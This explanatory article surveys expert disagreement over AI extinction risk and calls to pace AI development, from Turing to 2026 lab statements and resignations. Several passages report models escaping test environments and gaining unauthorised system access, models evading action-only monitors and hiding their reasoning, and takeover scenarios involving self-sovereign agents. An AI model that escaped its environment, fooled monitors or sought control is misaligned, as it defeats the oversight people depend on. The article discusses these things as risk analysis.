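# Expert Opinion on the Pace of AI and the Risk of Human Extinction

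## What the experts disagree about

People who study and build artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it could cause human extinction and how fast companies should develop it. The argument goes back to the 1950s, but it reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from its rival Anthropic over the danger. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

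Nine days after Coxon's post, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped start the research group Google Brain, called such warnings "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). In December 2023, he had told a US Senate forum that he estimated the chance of AI causing extinction at roughly one in ten million per century. In his statement to the forum, *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, he also called AI a critical part of the response to pandemics and climate change and objected to rules that would slow its benefits.

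### Three questions that public debate merges

Coxon and Ng address how likely AI is to cause human extinction, whether companies are developing it too fast, and whether it makes extinction from other causes less likely, for example by speeding up the search for a vaccine. An answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the other two, so the disagreement has more than two sides.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, says in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that AI will not kill everyone by 2030. He also signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, according to a list of signatories from The Verge that the blog Joe.My.God. reposted. These positions are consistent, because a technology that won't kill everyone can still be moving too fast if it spreads falsehoods or breaks things, and Marcus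 holds that AI already does harm.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to make the case that advanced AI threatens human existence. He also argued there that advanced AI could reduce the danger from other technologies, such as synthetic biology, in which case it might be safer to develop the AI first.

A person can even believe that the danger is high and still oppose slowing down, because they expect someone less careful to build advanced AI first. Coxon told Axios that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead. Someone else might expect AI to be an ordinary technology, neither lethal nor a defense against asteroids, and have no objection to its pace. All eight combinations of yes-or-no answers to the three questions are logically consistent.

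### The terms

Most of the terms in this section come from one scenario of how AI development could go wrong. A *frontier lab* is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and a *lab researcher* is someone who does or has done AI research at one. Lab researchers already use AI to help them build AI. *Recursive self-improvement* would occur if AI systems designed better AI systems, which then did the same. It might lead to *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work.

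*Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Poor alignment is a nuisance in a weak system, which someone can switch off, but in a much stronger system it could lead to *loss of control*, where people can no longer correct or stop the system.

Writers use the same words for different things when they describe what might follow from loss of control. *Extinction risk* is the probability that all humans die. *Disempowerment* is a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, which people could live through. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, calls both *existential risks*. The philosopher Toby Ord also extends that term to any permanent loss of humanity's entire potential. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) includes any risk from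 AI that would be morally as bad as extinction or worse. The choice of definition affects which outcomes an estimate counts. A plague that killed 99% of humanity would be the worst event in history, but it would not count towards extinction risk because some 80 million people would survive.

*Background risk* is the risk of extinction from everything other than advanced AI, such as pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. The word came into wide use in July 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI (Fortune, 2026). Pacing is a milder demand than a ban. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies,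 had called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is public support for it and a scientific consensus that it is safe.

### What a P(doom) figure means

*P(doom)* is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(A) is the probability of event A. The term started as shorthand among AI researchers and in the online rationalist community, and spread widely in 2023.

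A P(doom) is a subjective probability. An insurer can work out the chance of a house fire from past fires, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count, so a P(doom) of 10% measures only how strongly someone expects the disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has put the figure at 10% to 20%. He also told CNN that anyone who offers such an estimate is "really just making a wild guess", a remark quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. These guesses are still informative, since someone who says 10% plainly disagrees with someone who says one in ten million. But Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* pointed out that people inside a lab may use "10%" to express enormous uncertainty, while the public interprets it as they would the failure rate of an aircraft.

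Even sincere estimates are hard to compare when they cover different periods or give no date. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%, in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If a colleague said 25% before 2100 and a friend said 5% with no date, the percentages alone would make the colleague seem the most worried of the three and the friend the least.

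Now put the estimates on the same period. If the danger is equal in every year, a 10% chance of extinction per decade means a 90% chance of survival per decade. About 7.4 decades remain before 2100, so the chance of extinction by then is 1 − 0.9^7.4, or roughly 54%. On that assumption Hubinger is more than twice as pessimistic as the colleague. But the danger need not be equal in every year. Someone may expect it to peak when superintelligence arrives and to fall away afterwards if people survive. Then nearly all of the 10% belongs to the coming decade, the total to 2100 is barely higher, and the colleague is the more pessimistic after all. (The words "over 10%" are also only a floor. They fit a belief of 11% and a belief of 60% equally well.)

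The friend's 5% could mean very different things. If it means literal extinction at any time in the future, the friend is the least worried of the group. If it covers only the next two years, the same yearly danger would give 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, over ten years. The colleague's 25% may also depend on an unstated condition. Suppose it applies only if someone builds superintelligence before 2100, and the colleague gives that a one-in-five chance and sees no danger of extinction from lesser AI. The colleague's overall figure is then 0.25 × 0.2, or 5%, and the two may not disagree.

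Ranking experts by their P(doom) figures is close to meaningless without the event, period and condition each figure refers to. In 2023, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, estimated about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of an AI takeover. Lists of P(doom) figures tend to use the 50%. Hinton said in 2024 that his own impression was above 50%, but that he lowered it to 10% to 20% to account for the opinions of others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", without giving a date or specifying extinction.

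### From Turing to the open letters of 2023

Warnings about AI predate the technology. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. Less than a decade later, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that humans would be unable to stop them, as Veiga (2026) recounts in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, a mechanism now called recursive self-improvement. Good did not call for a slowdown, at a time when there was little AI development.

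In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree to one. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols. The letter said it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general.

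Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 names within a week of the letter's date, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later passed 31,000. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most eminent researchers in the field, also signed, as his institute, Mila, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The letter's stated concerns included propaganda, lost jobs, and nonhuman minds that might replace people, but the word "extinction" does not appear in it. A signature therefore expressed a view on the pace of AI and is poor evidence of how likely the signatory thought human extinction was.

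In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories agreed that the world should make it "a global priority" to reduce the danger of AI causing extinction, as it should with dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers hoped to show how many serious people shared a worry that was awkward to voice alone. More than 350 researchers and executives signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the three best-known frontier labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The organisers confirmed the signatures by email or personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

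The sentence's signatories agreed only that reducing the risk deserves a large effort. They did not commit to a probability, a date or a way extinction would happen, and they took no position on whether AI lowers background risk. They also did not call for a pause, so Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could sign and keep building frontier models without contradicting what they had signed.

Not everyone who signed the statement believed that AI might cause extinction. The security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the week he signed, that he did not think AI posed such a risk. He had taken the statement to rank AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". That is a strained reading of a sentence about extinction, but it shows that the signatures cannot simply be counted as forecasts.

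In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), critics of making extinction from AI a global priority argued that such a priority should be urgent as well as important. They asked whether the risk was as pressing as a pandemic then under way or a war that had made nuclear conflict an imminent threat. They also suspected industry leaders of proposing regulation that would entrench their own companies.

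### Who counts as an expert

Both documents were persuasive because of who signed them, so it matters whose signatures should carry weight. The Center for AI Safety sorted its signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", with Amodei in the first group and Altman in the second. The second group also includes Alan Robock, a climate scientist known for his work on nuclear winter, who presumably knows more than most programmers about what it would take to cause human extinction.

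Estimating extinction risk requires several kinds of knowledge. Machine-learning researchers know how models are trained and where they fail. Safety researchers know how well alignment and monitoring methods work, although many chose the field because they were already worried. Executives see budgets, schedules and unpublished results, but even the reassuring ones have money at stake in what the public believes. Jensen Huang, for example, runs Nvidia, which sells AI chips. He told reporters that "there is a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday and accused alarmed AI leaders of ulterior motives (Hong 2026, *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*).

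A *superforecaster* is a person with a proven record of accurate forecasts on questions that have since been settled. Superforecasters may know little about neural networks, but they should be good at not exaggerating small chances. It is uncertain whether this skill carries over to forecasting extinction, because their records come from questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has a track record on extinction.

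A person may also have expertise in only part of what they argue. Marcus argued that Coxon, who spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, could report what colleagues there believe, but that his other claims were partly speculative and partly outside his expertise. Even experts with very similar credentials disagree. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Bengio has put his P(doom) at 20%, near the top of Hinton's range, while LeCun has put his below 0.01%.

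Counting how many experts are worried does not settle the disagreement, because the result depends on which experts are counted. Shortly after the 2023 statement appeared, Ng (2023) cited the Stanford computer scientist Chris Manning's view in *Existential Risk?* that a "large, quiet majority" of the field builds useful software and does not share the fear. Ng later told the Senate forum that assessing the risk needs something better than "appealing to authority and taking the average of people's opinions". He proposed breaking each imagined catastrophe into steps and estimating the probability of each one. But those estimates would also rest on someone's judgment, because most of the steps have no more of a record to consult than extinction itself does.

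## Why researchers from AI labs are alarmed

The heads of the three best-known AI labs signed the 2023 statement on extinction. In June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees addressed a warning to the companies, titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI.

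They listed dangers ranging from deeper inequality to a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction", but they gave no probability and did not ask anyone to slow down. They wanted the freedom to speak, and wrote that companies should drop agreements that forbid criticism over safety, give staff an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, and promise not to punish people who go public after other channels fail.

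One of the seven, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI that April. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth in OpenAI shares. He told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that he saw a 70% chance of advanced AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. The estimate isn't tied to a date, and it includes catastrophes that most people would survive.

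### "Pacing the Frontier"

In the summer of 2026, PBS reported, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that models they were testing had broken out of their test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. On 28 July, employees of several frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It was milder than the public statement of two years earlier, but about a hundred times as many lab employees signed it. They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They added that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow the whole field. They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated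 AI development.

The statement doesn't mention extinction, and its signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause" but do want the option of one. Some signatories went further, including Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI and said the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company and said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

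The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories on the day of publication, when it had 1,134 entries, 867 named and 267 anonymous. By employer, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from smaller or less represented companies. The programmer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324.

Employees of Anthropic, the lab with the strongest reputation for worrying about safety, supplied 47% of the first day's signatures. The signatories were not all researchers, as recruiters and account executives signed alongside Dario Amodei, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. At least three people who had signed the 2024 letter signed again: Neel Nanda of Google, and William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who had both left OpenAI and now worked at Anthropic.

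### September 2026

On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that internal results gave him a "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped it would be common for labs to slow down voluntarily until they had shared safety standards, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. He did not give a probability of disaster.

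Jacob Coxon, who had signed "Pacing the Frontier", announced his resignation from Anthropic two days later, on a Tuesday. (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, says it was Monday.) He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He said the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability himself. He added that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private. As The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it is under, not fake.

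Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic backed him within hours. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team there and was writing in a personal capacity, said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "(or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps within a few years. He added that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

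Of the three, only Hubinger gave a number. His "within the next decade" runs to 2036, while Coxon's "by the end of the decade" runs to about 2030. Novara Media's headline, *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, combines Coxon's warning with Hubinger's time limit. Geoffrey Hinton then told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

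Fortune observed that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. Paul Christiano's statement the same week was more surprising. Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, had long expected AI to develop gradually enough for people to make it safe. He now wrote of a "meaningful risk" that a rapid acceleration would lead to a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", after which "most people could die". He estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and described these figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model.

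The occasion was Christiano's appointment to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, as the Foundation announced. He is also an observer without a vote on the company's own board, so he is neither an OpenAI employee nor a full outsider. Press accounts differed from the announcement. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, and Semafor reported that he was joining a "nonprofit safety team". Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he recuses himself from matters involving OpenAI.

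Later in September Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry must slow down improvements to frontier capabilities. He promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Sam Altman agreed and made the same promise for OpenAI, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but thought the details needed work. But Amodei thought that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how much democracies can slow down, and that stronger forms of global agreement are unlikely.

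### Christiano's November estimates

In November Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto that Hinton organises. He opened by saying he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as finding it "reasonably likely many people would die" during or soon after the takeover. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), Hinton told the same audience that superintelligence is closer than people had expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

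Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, gave figures in a podcast interview the following week. He said that if nobody slows down, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of a takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He put the risk over three years near 50%, but only if the labs take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail*).

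| Who and when | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, June 2024 | AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity | none given | 70% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | over 10% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 1 year | 4% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 3 years | 15% |
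| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | about 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover, if labs take no proactive steps | 3 years | near 50% |

Only Hubinger's figure is an estimate of extinction risk. Christiano's three-year figure was higher in November (50%) than in September (15%) partly because the November figure assumes that the labs fail to take proactive steps. He had probably also become more worried, as the one-year figures suggest. If his views had not changed, and proactive steps would remove the danger entirely, the two figures would imply that he gave the labs a 30% chance of failing to act, because 0.3 × 50% is 15%. If the steps would remove only part of the danger, the implied chance would be even smaller. That seems too trusting for someone who wrote in September that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

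### The argument behind the warnings

The people who gave these warnings share an argument, although few of them set it out in full. AI may soon automate AI research, and nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. The labs are racing one another and a failure could be irreversible, so AI development should slow down.

A person can accept this conclusion without thinking that disaster is likely. Christiano gives a 33% chance that a system able to overthrow the government arrives within a year, and a 10% chance of a takeover in that time. If a takeover requires such a system, and if both figures assume that nobody slows down, they imply that the system would lead to a takeover about 30% of the time. On that reading, Christiano thinks the system probably won't arrive within the year, and that people would probably keep control of it if it did. The risk of a takeover is still about one in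 ten, which hardly anyone would accept from a bridge or a vaccine.

### Will AI soon automate AI research?

Automating AI research could create a feedback loop. Human researchers take decades to raise and train, but once an AI system can do their job, a lab can run as many copies as its chips allow. Those copies look for better algorithms, which let the same chips run more or better copies. Whether the loop strengthens or weakens depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If doubling the total amount of research ever done more than doubles the number of AI researchers that a given stock of chips can run, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If it less than doubles that number, each doubling takes longer, and the loop weakens on its own. Christiano thinks the evidence is very uncertain but suggests that the doublings may get faster. In that case, he wrote, six months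 of fully automated research could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

The labs' own records are the best evidence that automation is under way. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier and now write most of the code at major AI companies. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in mid-August, and that several teams stopped holding office hours because AI agents now handle much of the troubleshooting.

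But more code and more experiments do not necessarily mean faster progress. In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI development, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). DeepMind's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The lab attributed one new model's unusually good score to more computing power and organisational investment. According to OpenAI's figures, more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents between four and eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and people still chose nearly all of the research directions.

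This is strong evidence against the idea that the loop had already taken off by the autumn of 2026. It is weaker evidence about 2027 or 2028, because the share of work that needs a human can fall sharply within a year, and even DeepMind's account soon changed. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Pachocki's more confident forecast depends on internal results that outsiders can't inspect. Christiano said full automation could take several months to several years. The premise is only that AI *may* soon automate research, which is hard to deny.

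### Does anyone know how to align a superintelligence?

Pachocki describes two families of training methods and a weakness in each. The first rewards a model for following a written set of principles, usually with another AI as the judge. This works well on average, but the model may behave differently in situations that training did not cover. The second steers the model towards the parts of its initial training text in which a decent character speaks and acts. Later training can weaken that character. If engineers reward the model strongly enough for reaching difficult goals, it can learn to distort decent-sounding reasoning to justify whatever reaches the goal.

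Both weaknesses concern generalisation, meaning whether good behaviour in training carries over to new circumstances. A superintelligence would face many circumstances that no tester had thought of, and might detect when it was not being monitored. Marks wrote that current methods can "nudge" AI towards better behaviour but cannot robustly align it. He said the plan, to the extent there is one, is to make each generation of AI good enough at alignment to align the next one better than people could. According to Patel, Christiano thinks that no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence.

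If labs cannot guarantee good behaviour in advance, they need to catch bad behaviour when it happens. OpenAI does this mainly by reading a model's chain of thought, the working that it writes out before it answers. If engineers reward only the final result and never the working, the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there. Pachocki reported that this method is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and engineers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at controlling their own reasoning, and they can solve more problems without writing any working.

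The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found the same trend from outside the labs in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). Frontier models increasingly solved hard problems without visible reasoning, and newer models were better at controlling what their reasoning revealed when testers asked them to. When told to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute concluded that other monitoring methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. The results show that a lab would find it harder to notice if a model deceived its monitors, but they are not evidence that any model would do so unprompted, because the tests measured only what models can do on request.

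Critics can answer that alignment has been improving too. Pachocki himself called GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September 2026, significantly better aligned than its predecessor. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic say that more powerful models follow their users' intentions better most of the time, but that the consequences are worse when they don't. The first aeroplanes flew before anyone had a complete theory of flight, and labs may likewise solve alignment piece by piece as they build. Critics can also point out that the models in use have not caused a catastrophe.

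METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, examined this kind of reassurance in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

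This review supports the alarm more than it weakens it. If models are safe mainly because they lack certain abilities, they will stop being safe as they gain those abilities. But the review also undercuts any claim that the models of mid-2026 were already about to take control.

### Are the labs really forced to race?

Marks said developers continue despite the danger because they believe they are competing with less responsible developers who would misuse AI or build it less safely, and because they have commercial incentives. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate from The Information that Anthropic agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public.

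Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) argued that two labs may both want the field to slow down, yet racing seems better to each whatever the other does. A lab can gain the lead by racing if its rival slows, and if its rival races, a lab that slows loses its place and makes the world little safer. Both therefore race, though both would prefer a shared slowdown. If the comparison is right, one would expect the head of a leading lab to endorse a slowdown, and Altman spoke of the "need" to slow AI the day after "Pacing the Frontier" appeared.

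The comparison is flawed, though, because in a true prisoner's dilemma each side wants to cheat even when it is certain that the other will cooperate. A lab leader who believed that racing carried a 10% chance of killing everyone, including the leader's own family, would have little reason to race against a rival who had verifiably stopped. The obstacle is the lack of proof that the rival has slowed down. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is sure the other will. It is much easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, because reliable inspection removes most of the reason to cheat. The request for pacing tools makes the most sense if the labs are in this kind of game. If their leaders still want the lead with inspection in place, then the commercial incentives that Marks mentioned are driving them more than the fear of reckless rivals.

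A lab can also slow down on its own, at least for a while. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work after the summer's incidents. But OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August, nine days before Pachocki published his essay. So the race is partly a choice, as Coxon insisted when he asked lab researchers whether they should keep their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'".

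The US government sees the race as one between countries. "We can't pause," the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on the day Coxon resigned, "because the Chinese won't pause". If Bessent is right, an agreement among American labs would not be enough to stop the race, and the statement calls for an international effort for that reason. No Chinese lab is among the main employers of its signatories.

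### Could a failure be irreversible?

Engineers usually learn from failures, for example by investigating an aircraft crash to make the next design safer. Losing control of AI would leave no chance to do this. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described one way it might happen, in which "self-sovereign" AI agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, so that no single company could switch them off. Christiano argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that humans would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it.

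This premise has the least direct evidence. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, and people have regained control after every known incident. Supporters of fast development can reasonably argue that small failures have come first and served as warnings, and that companies and governments will keep adapting as long as the failures grow gradually. Christiano used to hold a similar view, but he now doubts there will be enough time to adapt, because an automated research loop could take AI from manageable to unmanageable within months. Much of the case for irreversibility therefore depends on how strong the feedback loop is, and anyone who doubts the loop should doubt this premise too.

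The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations set up, examined the OpenAI incident in September. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the panel warned that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems. It did not predict a disaster.

Even an irreversible failure might not cause extinction. Christiano defines a takeover as disempowerment. He expects that many people would die, perhaps because the new systems would leave the planet less habitable, but he did not say that everyone would. To argue that a takeover would lead to extinction, someone has to explain why the AI systems would kill everyone or make the planet uninhabitable. Hubinger's estimate implies that he takes this possibility seriously, but he did not explain this step in his post. The argument supports fear of a permanent loss of control better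 than it supports fear of extinction.

### Does it follow that the pace should slow?

The people who accept the premises want different things. "Pacing the Frontier" asked for tools. Pachocki wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce safety standards that labs must meet before they continue. Christiano went furthest, saying in November that labs should stop improving their algorithms "right now" until they can keep their models and research secrets safe from theft.

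Contrary to the usual argument about China, he also claimed that a period of restraint would protect the American lead, at least if the labs used it to improve their security. If American labs race ahead with poor security, he said, China could steal a superintelligence while it is still being developed. The labs would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong, because China would have a copy.

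Pachocki recommends slowing down, but he also gives the best case against it in the same essay. He argues that other people's AI will soon be able to break into all but the most secure computer systems and may help someone design a dangerous virus, so defenders will need powerful AI of their own in time to respond. He doesn't think this excuses recklessness, but it is a serious objection to slowing down. A delay would also postpone medical and economic benefits.

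He also mentions the difficulty that progress on alignment has usually come together with general progress in AI. Training from human feedback, which taught the first chatbots to be helpful, needed capable language models, and nobody could monitor a chain of thought until models had one. If safety research needs the newest models, a complete halt to AI development could stop safety research too, and the world would restart a few years later knowing little more than before. This is a stronger objection to a long ban on all frontier training than to Pachocki's proposal to let labs scale up only as fast as their confidence in safety grows. It is hardly an objection to a pause that lets researchers keep studying the most powerful existing models.

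### Those who left and those who stayed

Kokotajlo left OpenAI, and Coxon left Anthropic to quit the industry. Alex Turner, who worked on safety at Google DeepMind, said in September that he had left in June over similar concerns. He wrote of the prospect that AI could kill everyone, "It was literally my day job to think about how to stop that." Hubinger, Marks, Pachocki and Amodei describe much the same danger but continue to work at the labs. The two groups disagree much less about the size of the risk than about how to respond to it.

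In posts quoted by TechSpot, Coxon described the usual reason for staying. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes well, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". This reasoning assumes that someone will build superintelligence whatever Anthropic does. On this view, being at the front lets a careful lab study the most capable models, set an example for the industry, be heard in Washington, and perhaps use its lead to work on safety when it matters most. Pachocki says OpenAI's leaders similarly sought huge amounts of computing power because they thought that only a lab at the frontier could influence how advanced AI turns out.

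Marks gave a narrower reason for doing safety research at Anthropic. He hopes it will make the worst outcomes less likely. A researcher could accept this reason and still think that Anthropic should never have entered the AI race.

The argument for having a careful lab at the front of AI development has two weaknesses. First, any lab can make it. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each believe they are the most responsible, each has a reason to go faster, but at most one of them can be right. Second, a careful lab speeds up the race by competing well, so it does good on balance only if its later caution does more good than the lost time would have.

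The other weakness is that a lab may not stay careful. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he was afraid that it would, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". According to Novara Media, the Financial Times reported shortly before he resigned that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the UK's safety testing institute. But OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, which is the kind of influence that those who stay hope to have.

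## The view that AI will protect humanity from extinction

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but he also thinks humanity would be in worse trouble without AI. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), he described AI as "almost like the cavalry." He doubts that countries will act together on climate change soon enough to make a meaningful difference, so he expects any solution to come from better technology. He said AI might help cure every disease and develop fusion power, better batteries or new superconductors in ten years or so.

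In the week the 2023 statement appeared, Andrew Ng wrote on Twitter that the next pandemic, climate change and another asteroid were existential risks to large parts of humanity, and that AI would be a key part of the solution. He concluded that anyone who wanted humanity to survive the next thousand years should want AI to go faster. That December, he told the US Senate forum that people who study the risks AI adds must also count the risks it lowers. He reasons that human intelligence is expensive, since training a good doctor takes years and a great deal of money, but AI can be cheap, so it could give a whole society better guidance on its biggest problems. He has asked whether the world is better off with more or less intelligence, a question OODA Loop used as a headline.

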